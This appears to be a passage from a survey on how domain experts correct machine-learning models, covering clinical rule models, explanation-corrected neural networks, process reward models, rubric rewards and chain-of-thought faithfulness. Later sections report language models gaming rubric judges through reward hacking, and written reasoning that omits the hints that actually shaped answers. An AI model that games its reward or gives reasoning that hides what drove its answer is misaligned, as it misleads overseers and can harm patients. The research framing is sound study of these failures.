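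These clinicians did not rate the rules blind, so their approval is harder to interpret. The same applies to *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, in which medical experts inspected seven learned rules and considered six of them reasonable and useful.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the system on 4,177 MIMIC patients with 2,529 episodes of instability. The table compares it with the original random forest at two alert thresholds. The F1 score combines the share of episodes that a system predicts with the share of its alerts that are correct.

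| | Expert-augmented rules | Forest, default threshold | Forest, threshold tuned for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes predicted | 1,045 | 851 | 1,109 |
| Median warning time | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The expert-augmented system raised about one alert per patient every 20 hours, and more than 70% of its alerts were correct. The figures for the tuned forest imply that only a little over half of its alerts were correct, but it predicted slightly more episodes and gave twice as much warning. A hospital would have to choose between fewer false alarms and earlier warnings. Wang, Gu and colleagues think the experts' conservative rules may explain why the expert-augmented system misses more than half of the episodes. They argue that 20 minutes' warning can still be enough to act, but no prospective study has tested whether patients benefit.

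It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts. On the Guangzhou test patients, the F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after the lasso removed rules, and to 0.56 after the experts' revisions. The last step also included the new thresholds, which might have improved the score without any change to the rules.

Clinicians also helped decide what counted as an episode by reviewing every period of low blood pressure or oxygen and judging whether it called for treatment. If staff treated a patient early enough to prevent the drop, the period counted as stable, so a correct warning about that patient would count as a false alarm. Successful treatment made patients in danger look safe, as it did for the asthmatics in the pneumonia records.

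### When experts share a mistake

Expert-augmented machine learning treats the experts' average opinion as the truth, and the disagreement score gives it the most weight when they agree. That makes sense if experts err independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. But clinicians learn from similar textbooks and use the same clinical scores, so they can make the same mistake. When they do, their agreement increases the penalty on a correct rule.

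Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that input from experts who share a bias is "not a useful addition". It can also do harm, because the model may lose a correct rule. One of the penalties that Gennatas and colleagues propose adds four times the largest standard deviation to the denominator, so differences in agreement change a penalty by at most a fifth. This reduces the extra penalty for rules on which experts agree, but a rule that contradicts a shared mistake still receives a penalty.

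In *Predicting post–liver transplant outcomes in patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure*, Ge, Digitale and colleagues (2023) asked 15 liver specialists from around the world to rate rules for predicting death after a liver transplant in California. The specialists' top rule for death within a year was a high MELDNa score, a standard measure of liver disease severity, but the model ranked it tenth. Across the study, specialists favoured familiar measures such as age and white blood cell count, which might reflect a shared preference, while the model gave more weight to calcium, sodium and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase.

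Ge and colleagues dropped the most disputed quarter of the rules. The AUC for death within a year was 0.707, compared with 0.719 for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the patients came from the same database, so the test did not include the kind of change in data that expert knowledge might guard against. The specialists may also have been right about their own patients. Transplant patients in California tend to have unusually high MELDNa scores, so a rule that works well in Europe or Asia may be less informative there.

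Experts and records can also share a bias, which the disagreement score can't detect. Digitale and colleagues say that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to take a child off a ventilator, not whether the child could have come off earlier. If a unit keeps one group of children on ventilators for too long, its records will show few successful removals, and clinicians used to this practice will probably rate the group's chances as low. A rule that predicts low chances for the group will then have a disagreement score near zero and keep its full influence.

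The survey's wording can also leave a wrong reason undetected, because clinicians rate how likely an outcome is for a group of patients, not how likely it would be without treatment. A doctor who thinks of asthma as a danger would rate asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk, and the disagreement with the model would expose the pattern. But if the doctor remembers how promptly hospitals treat asthmatics, they would correctly rate the risk as low, and the rule would stay in the model.

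## Cases of experts correcting neural networks

Clinicians can flatten a curve in an additive model or drop a rule from a rule list because these models store each reason in one place. A neural network spreads its reasons over many weights that no expert can read or edit. An expert's objection can be used to train the network further, or only to change the explanation that people see. Either way, the explanation ends up looking right to the expert, but the predictions improve only if the network has changed.

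### A biologist and sugar beet leaves

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from the leaves of healthy and deliberately infected plants, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 showed infected tissue, and about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths for each pixel, including some beyond visible light. The researchers trained one network on the full hyperspectral images and another on ordinary colour images made from three of the wavelengths.

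The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, and the colour network reached 89%. The researchers considered 99% suspicious for such a difficult task, so they computed GradCAM heatmaps and grouped similar ones. The heatmaps showed that the hyperspectral network identified infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected discs reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones. Leaves in a field do not lie on agar, so this clue would be useless there.

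A plant biologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the networks were always wrong to rely on the background. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction by applying her rule to every image, masking everything except the leaf. They then retrained the networks from the same starting weights with a penalty on GradCAM. In explanatory interactive learning, the expert is supposed to correct one prediction after another, but here a single rule was enough because the leaf is easy to separate from the agar and nothing in the background is relevant. Such a rule would not work for a medical tube that lies across the lung in an X-ray.

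Schramowski and colleagues had no test images without the agar, so they replaced the background in the existing ones and left the leaf as it was. The table shows the hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy:

| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of all background areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the full images | 50% | 82% |

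Replacing the background lowered the original network's score by 18 or 49 percentage points, depending on the replacement, and the corrected network's by 8 or 13. The correction therefore reduced the network's reliance on the background. Some of the remaining drop may occur because the altered images look unnatural, so it is hard to say how much the corrected network still relies on the background.

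The heatmaps also changed to highlight only the leaf, covering nearly all of it in healthy samples and often marking the disease spots in infected ones. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy on altered images, because the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at the heatmaps. The corrected network could still classify infected leaves that had no visible symptoms, mainly by using wavelengths outside the visible range.

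The colour network did not have those wavelengths. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 and found none that gave acceptable heatmaps in every run. At the setting they reported, accuracy fell from 89% to 87% and the network still used the background in some of its decisions. The biologist's rule was just as valid for the colour images, but those images contained less evidence that the network could use instead of the agar.

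Replacing the background before training was a simpler alternative. A network trained this way reached 86% on test images whose backgrounds had also been replaced, slightly more than the corrected network's 82%. It reached only 56% on the original images, probably because its training images contained no agar.

### Insulin doses with corrected explanations

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the experts' corrections were incorporated into the explanations instead. The neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a Shanghai hospital has used it since December 2022.

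The software explains a recommendation much as LIME does, by fitting a regression to the doses that the network recommends for altered versions of the patient's data. The regression has a coefficient for each feature and each pair of features, and these coefficients are the explanation. Three specialists reviewed the explanations and worked with engineers to turn their objections into five kinds of constraint. For example, a rise in blood sugar should not appear as a reason for less insulin. With the constraints, the regression minimises

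mismatch with the network's doses + Σₖ λₖ · Constraintₖ(α),

where α stands for the coefficients and λₖ sets the strength of constraint k. The network enters this calculation only through the doses it has already produced. The methods describe no step that retrains it, so its recommendations appear to have stayed the same.

A simplified example shows what can happen. Suppose the network lowers the dose by 1 unit when a patient's blood sugar rises, which would be a wrong reason. An accurate explanation gives this feature a coefficient of −1. If a constraint adds a penalty of 9·α² to negative coefficients, the regression minimises

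(α + 1)² + 9·α²,

and the coefficient becomes −0.1. The explanation now shows almost no effect, but the network still lowers the dose by 1 unit.

One of the study's examples leaves this possibility open. A patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose. The specialists considered that wrong, and the corrected explanation showed an increase. The original explanation may have misdescribed the network, since a regression with so many coefficients can be inaccurate. But if that explanation was accurate, the correction hid a fault in a system that doctors were using.

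#### Why agreement could rise

Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. They picked the three features that should matter most for each recommendation. The explanations' top ten features included 58.6% of these picks in the original version and 80.6% in the final one. The share of items showing an appropriate feature, direction and size of effect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

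Blinding kept the endocrinologists from favouring the new explanations, but they were judging whether the explanations matched medical opinion. The constraints had built medical opinion into the new explanations, so agreement could rise regardless of what the network relied on. To measure faithfulness, the researchers could have altered patients' data and checked which explanations better predicted how the network's dose changed.

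Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the network's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89, when explanations were added, was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy barely changed.

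Explanations can affect trust even when the predictions are identical. Schramowski and colleagues redesigned Teso and Kersting's student experiment and ran it online with 106 people, who all saw the same predictions. Participants who saw explanations converge on a wrong rule trusted the model less than those who saw correct explanations or none. If explanations affect trust this strongly, correcting only the explanation can remove a doctor's reason to be suspicious of the model.

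#### Shuffled explanations

The insulin researchers also tested whether doctors would accept even a faulty explanation. For ten cases, they randomly reassigned the effects to different features, and experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. The doctors saw these explanations beside the network's dose and did not know they were faulty. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists this condition for both junior and senior doctors.

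The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one benefit score. With faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and in some comparisons turned into harm, especially among junior doctors. This suggests that the doctors took the content of the explanations into account. But the combined score penalizes doctors for losing confidence when they see a nonsensical explanation, which is a sensible reaction. The test also used only ten cases. The shuffled explanations were implausible by design, so the test provides little evidence about plausible explanations that misdescribe the network, which the constraints might produce.

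### Explanations that feed the prediction

Some networks compute their prediction from the explanation, so correcting the explanation can also change the prediction. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built such a network for breast masses in mammograms. It classifies a mass by its margin, which may be clearly defined, fuzzy or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards, a sign of cancer). The network learns prototypes, which are typical patches from training images, and compares each patch of a new image with them. The similarity is

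s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where d is the squared distance between the patch and the prototype in the network's internal features, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With a negligible ε, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 9 gives 0.11. The network averages the best matches, uses them to score each type of margin, and predicts cancer from those scores. A radiologist can see which patches matched which prototypes.

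An existing prototype network, tried first, had high validation accuracy but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. A radiologist on the team then marked the margins in 30 of the dataset's 1,136 images, which came from 484 patients. Training penalised a prototype for matching anything outside the marks, or anything at all in an image of a different class. Unlike the biologist in the sugar beet study, the radiologist marked individual images by hand.

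Barnett and colleagues report that the marks improved both accuracy and explanations, and that the final network was as good at classifying margins as an ordinary network trained on the same data. Even with both results, the irrelevant regions could still influence the network, because in a deep convolutional network the features of one patch also depend on the pixels around it. A match on the margin can therefore partly reflect the surrounding tissue.

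#### Fraud analysts and named concepts

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) used concepts that fraud analysts already work with, such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history". Their network, JOEL, scores 12 such concepts for a payment, then computes the risk of fraud from those scores. In the intended loop, an analyst sees the scores, decides whether to accept the payment and reports which concepts justified the decision, and the network trains on this feedback.

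Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai first trained JOEL on an online retailer's payments. A program labelled the concepts by translating the rules of an older fraud-detection system. Three analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and selected the patterns they noticed in each. The researchers used 1,000 of these payments for further training and the other 561 for testing.

The average AUC for predicting the analysts' concepts rose from 0.539 to 0.613. Almost half of this gain came from one concept, "suspicious items", whose AUC rose from 0.29 to 0.71. AUC fell for four concepts, and four ended below 0.5, which is worse than a random ranking. Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently.

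Like the agreement rate in the insulin study, these figures measure how well explanations match what experts say. JOEL differs because it uses the concept scores to make its decisions, so the feedback could have changed which payments the network classified as fraudulent. Balayan and colleagues do not report fraud-detection results after the analysts' feedback, so it is unclear whether the decisions improved.

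They also acknowledge that a network might not use a concept's meaning in its decision. Training adjusts the concept scores both to match the concept labels and to help detect fraud, so the score called "suspicious email" can carry information about something else, such as the delivery address. An analyst could check this by changing a payment's delivery address and seeing whether the email score changes.

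### A clinician, a coding agent and chest drains

In a recent case, a clinician identified a network's wrong reason for its predictions without looking at any explanation of them. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. X-rays of treated patients therefore show both the collapsed lung and the drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network is least useful for new patients, who have no drain yet.

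*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio et al., 2026) describes a system in which clinicians state what they want in ordinary language and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, builds the model. A clinician asked for a pneumothorax classifier that depended less on chest drains. The training data did not record which patients had drains, so the agent proposed training a drain detector first, and the clinician approved. On separate test images, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate overall.

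The agent used the detector's labels to balance the training data so that drains were less predictive of the diagnosis. It also added a second output that learned to detect drains from the network's internal features, and trained those features to prevent it from doing so.

On test images from the same source, the partial correlation between drains and the network's pneumothorax predictions fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no role. They also tested the network on X-rays without drains from several other sources:

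| Source of X-rays without drains | AUC without the correction | AUC with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The AUC rose in all five patient groups. This is good evidence that the network itself changed, because it could not have used a drain to classify their images.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the clinician's advice, because the agent also added general measures against overfitting, which could improve accuracy without any knowledge of drains. Repeating the training with randomly assigned drain labels would separate the two effects, as the wrong masks did in visual question answering. The drain detector also supplied the test labels, so its errors may affect the figures. Patients with drains differ from those without in other ways too, such as how ill they are.

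The model is a research prototype. Six clinicians tried the development system, and three of them said models built this way need extensive external testing before clinical use. According to the agent's instructions, nobody has validated the pneumothorax model for patients who already have a drain.

### Changing the disputed feature

The most direct test of a correction is to change the disputed feature, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the prediction moves less than before. For a classifier f, this can be measured as

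S = share of cases in which f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the original case and x′ is the same case with only the disputed feature changed. For a dose or a probability, the average size of the change can replace the share. Researchers should calculate S on the same cases before and after the correction. In the insulin study, a dosing network that nobody had retrained would give exactly the same value both times, however much its explanations had improved.

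*Stable but Wrong* (2026) applies this measure to a network that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Adding the patch to 9,000 pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the patch. Further training on counterexamples lowered the first network's figure to about 10%, still much higher than the second's.

A low S is not enough, because a network that gives every case the same answer would score 0. A correction should also preserve or improve accuracy where the spurious feature cannot help. In *Stable but Wrong*, accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Researchers can also change a feature that should matter, such as the disease itself, and check that the prediction still changes.

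The same test can show that a suspicious explanation needs no correction. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes language models whose explanations contained clinically implausible evidence. In a hernia case, the explanation included information about the skin, but removing it did not undermine the diagnosis. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, removing a mention of the disease from the patient's history sharply reduced the model's preference for that diagnosis. A clinician might have objected to both explanations, but only the myasthenia case showed that the model relied on the evidence.

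Changing one feature of an X-ray is harder than removing a phrase and usually requires an image generator. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* reports that changing the X-ray view altered 59.3% of predictions in the most biased setting. Adding generated images with altered views to the training data reduced this to 11.5%. A network trained on generated images may learn to ignore the generator's version of a view without ignoring the real one, so real X-rays would be a stronger test. The generator may also change more than intended, a problem that the radiologists who checked the images for *RoentMod* were guarding against.

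Even a perfect edit shows only how much a network relies on the feature that someone thought to change. In the worked example with a hospital tag and a dark border, a network trained on labels alone gives the lungs, tag and border equal weights of 0.67, and removing the tag lowers its score by 1.33. After the radiologist marks only the tag as irrelevant, removing the tag lowers the score by just 0.21, but removing the border lowers it by 1.89, up from 1.33. A test that removed only the tag would make the correction look successful. Testing the network on X-rays from a hospital that uses neither the tag nor the border would expose the problem, even if nobody had thought of the border.

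## Experiments with expert feedback on language models' reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so an expert can object to a specific sentence instead of a region of a heatmap. Researchers have turned such objections into training by having people mark individual steps of the reasoning or write criteria for scoring whole answers, both of which apply to the text the model writes. They have also had people judge features inside the network, which are part of the computation that produces the text.

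### Marking steps

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model only for its final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the full reward. *Process supervision* also rewards the individual steps. In the best-known early experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step can lower it sharply. Steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.17. When the reward model chose the best of many solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a similar model trained on final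 answers.

In medicine, whether a reasoning step is right often depends on the patient. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, give an example of reasoning that includes an invented blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. To study such errors, they had language models insert 14 types of error into correct reasoning about medical questions, such as altered doses, fabricated findings and deleted allergy checks.

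Eighty-six physicians at Chinese hospitals then reviewed the material. For each question, a physician checked the original reasoning and rewrote any incorrect steps. The physician then compared the altered reasoning with the software's list of planted errors and corrected the list where it named the wrong step or type of error. In almost every case, a second physician checked the first one's work. These checkers corrected 2,735 of 15,982 records (17.1%).

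The first reviewers also found mistakes in 12.2% of the original reasoning, which was supposed to be correct. The rate was 17.7% for reasoning written by experts and 5.3% for reasoning generated by language models. The generated reasoning may have had a lower rate because Zheng and colleagues had kept it only if it reached the right answer, or because physicians find fault less easily with fluent text.

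Three other language models then voted on each of the physicians' corrections, and a correction needed at least two votes to pass. The models could not rewrite a correction, but if they rejected it, the researchers dropped the whole question. This removed 1,600 of the 14,981 questions. The vote guards against careless or overly strict reviewers, but it also discards cases in which a physician knows something the models do not, which are the cases where an expert's judgement is most useful.

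Zheng and colleagues used the reviewed data to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to mark steps. It caught 76.7% of the erroneous steps, compared with 70.1% when they trained it on the same questions without the physicians' review. It also raised false alarms in 2.1% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 5.6% without the review. The test labels had gone through the same review, so part of this gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions.

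Omissions, which leave no false statement to mark, were the hardest errors to catch. The trained model found 97.5% of wrong quantities but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as failing to consider the patient's kidneys before recommending a scan with contrast dye.

The step checker may also reach its verdicts for the wrong reasons. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged. A checker that compared the steps with the patient's details should have rejected many of them, but 96.7% of the step checker's verdicts stayed the same. In a separate test, a simple classifier that saw one step at a time, without the question or the neighbouring steps, could partly tell planted errors from correct steps (AUC 0.75). The planted errors evidently leave traces in the wording that a model's unprompted errors may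 not.

The step scores helped a little in choosing answers. Three language models each produced 64 solutions per question, and Zheng and colleagues weighted the solutions' votes by their step scores. Accuracy rose by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over a plain majority vote, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. The physicians' work made the checker better at finding errors, but nobody used the checker to train a model's reasoning, so their work has not yet been shown to improve that reasoning.

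### Writing criteria

With a rubric, an expert states in advance what a good answer should contain, and a second language model, the judge, checks each new answer against the list. The usual score is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose an asthmatic patient writes that they have a fever and increasing trouble breathing:

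| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek urgent care | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending leftover antibiotics | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends drinking fluids | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

Answer A earns 1.9 of 2.9 points, and so does answer B, which leaves out the one piece of advice that matters most.

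Most of the experiments below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an advantage of

(r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Answers A and B would receive the same advantage, so training would not favour the safer one.

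#### Rubrics written by models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to train models in medicine and science. Expert-written rubrics were scarce, so language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer in place of an expert. The example above uses the weights the researchers assigned to criteria labelled essential, pitfall, important and optional.

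For one comparison, they also had physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria for scoring the replies. They trained models on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In the versions with a rubric, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating instead of adding up points.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
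|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no further information | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen the reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria that a model derived from a good answer worked about as well as criteria written by physicians. Scores were almost four points lower when the model had no reference answer, so expert knowledge still made a difference. An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing or approving one answer as by listing criteria. However, the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and scored the main evaluations, so models could raise their scores by learning which flaws it fails to penalize.

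#### Rubrics from a hundred expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard wanted to train a model that rewrites a user's question as a better search query. Experts first graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers derived four weighted criteria from the explanations: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and other key terms (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). Before training, they checked that a judge model using these criteria ranked rewrites as the experts did. They do not report how many experts took part or how long the grading took.

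A graded reward also solves a technical problem. If the reward is 1 when the search finds the answer and 0 when it does not, a group of eight rewrites often receives eight identical rewards. With a 10% chance of success per rewrite, this happens with probability

0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43,

and the model then learns nothing from that question. In a trial before training, only 6.5% of groups had differing rewards under the all-or-nothing scheme. A graded measure of search results raised the share to 41.4%, and adding the experts' criteria raised it to 44.6%.

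The graded measure alone did not improve the searches. The answer appeared among the top three results for 71.9% of test questions, the same as with no rewriting. With the experts' criteria added, the figure rose to 74.0%. With the all-or-nothing reward it was 68.0%, but this comparison is not quite fair because the researchers replaced groups with identical rewards only in the graded versions.

The two-point gain over the graded measure suggests that the content of the criteria mattered. However, each setting had only one training run, and Bansal and colleagues did not compare the experts' rubric with one written by a model alone. They also tested the experts' rubric on general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones. Most people can see whether a query has lost a name, so the experiment shows how to get more use out of a small number of judgements but provides little evidence about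 the value of financial expertise.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

Rubric training can damage the answers it is meant to improve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the clearest medical case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on machine-written medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which published work usually reports. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

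After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. A language model, not clinicians, scored both measures. But in two other comparisons, judge models given the answers without a rubric also favoured the untrained model.

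The researchers could see the cause in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test barely changed it (+0.3), as did deleting the most important advice (−0.9); paraphrasing alone changed it by about one point. Under this reward, a model gains more from mentioning many things than from getting the central decision right.

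#### Faulty judges and incomplete criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of the problem. One is the judge, which may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet. The researchers tracked the criteria for which a medical model had newly begun to earn credit, and had three stronger models check whether the credit was deserved. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related topic instead of the specific point.

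The other source is the rubric. Even after training with the better judge, strong models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those judging without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A more careful judge cannot fix this, because the judge already applies the criteria correctly and they don't cover the qualities that got worse.

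Judges can give unearned credit even when physicians write the rubric. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on HealthBench's criteria and found that the reward rose while stronger judges' scores on the same criteria fell. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs between regions. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The judge awards the point even though the model only remarks that guidelines vary by region.

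To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When they deleted only general statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the awards, respectively. The judges responded to the missing content, but far too weakly. The figures depend on how thoroughly the editing model removed the content that met the criterion.

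#### Proposed repairs

One fix is to keep an answer from making up for failing one criterion by meeting another. ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all its criteria. In the asthma example, urgent care and antibiotics could form one group worth 1.9 points, and the other two criteria a group worth 1.0. Answer A would still score 0.66, but answer B would fall to 0.34. ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care.

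| Reward for the 4B medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers limited in length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause of the loss. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of it, and a single rating for the whole list did equally well. But every version trained with rubric rewards remained far below the untrained model. Training the model to imitate a set of example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, which again suggests that a good answer contains information that a list of its properties leaves out.

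Deciding which requirements must be met together is a clinical judgement, but in ProRubric a language model grouped them. Physicians might do this better because they know which omissions other advice can't make up for, though the researchers did not test this.

Fan and Yoon change how the judge awards credit. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their system also rewrites vague criteria during training, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points.

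Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise unnecessary and incorrect content directly. They point out that about 90% of the criteria in a widely used rubric dataset ask for something to be present and fewer than 9% for something to be absent. Their reward, FORK, combines the usual rubric score R with precision P, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. With equal weight on both, it is

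2PR / (P + R).

An answer that meets 80% of the rubric with 20% precision scores 0.32. One that meets 70% with 60% precision scores 0.65, although its ordinary rubric reward would be lower.

On medical questions, a judge without a rubric preferred the model trained with FORK to the untrained model in 68.0% of comparisons, compared with 10.6% for a model trained with the standard reward. This is the most complete reversal of the problem so far, though the judge was again a language model. FORK also depends more heavily on a complete rubric, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. A useful warning that the rubric omits therefore lowers the score.

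### Whether the approved reasoning produced the answer

Even a careful reviewer and an honest judge see only the reasoning the model writes down. Xu and colleagues' tests suggested that medical answers often do not depend on that written reasoning. Rewarding better written reasoning may then produce text that physicians approve while leaving the wrong reason in place, much as correcting a network's explanation can hide the fact that the network itself was not corrected.

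Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which models trained by reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged using such hints less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a finding that models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In that case, a physician who reads the later steps is reviewing a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

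Newer measurements show that the rate at which models acknowledge an influence in their reasoning depends on how it reaches them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports testing 15 models with cues about what someone would prefer. In every model, the written reasoning stated a commitment to act on the preference less often when the cue was implicit than when it was explicit. It also did so less often when the cue came from a software tool's output than when it came from the user. If a medical system fetches patient records with such a tool, a misleading detail in a record would reach the model through the channel that its reasoning acknowledges less often.

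Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to work something out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes tests of eleven models with hints encoded, for example, as a multiplication of large numbers or a logic puzzle. Models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing, unless they were told to conceal it. An expert can therefore trust the written steps of a long dose calculation more than the reasons given for a quick diagnosis. But many spurious features, such as a patient's race or the name of a hospital, can sway an answer without any working out, as a plain hint can.

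#### Training models to report what influenced them

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their own answers would change if a certain part of the input were missing. No expert had to supply the correct prediction, because the researchers could find it by running the model with and without that part. They did this for hints in multiple-choice questions, moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and decisions to refuse a request depending on the user's stated role.

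Such training may change the model's behaviour, in which case the model learns to describe how it used to behave. Guo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, which reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the reports fitted the old behaviour better.

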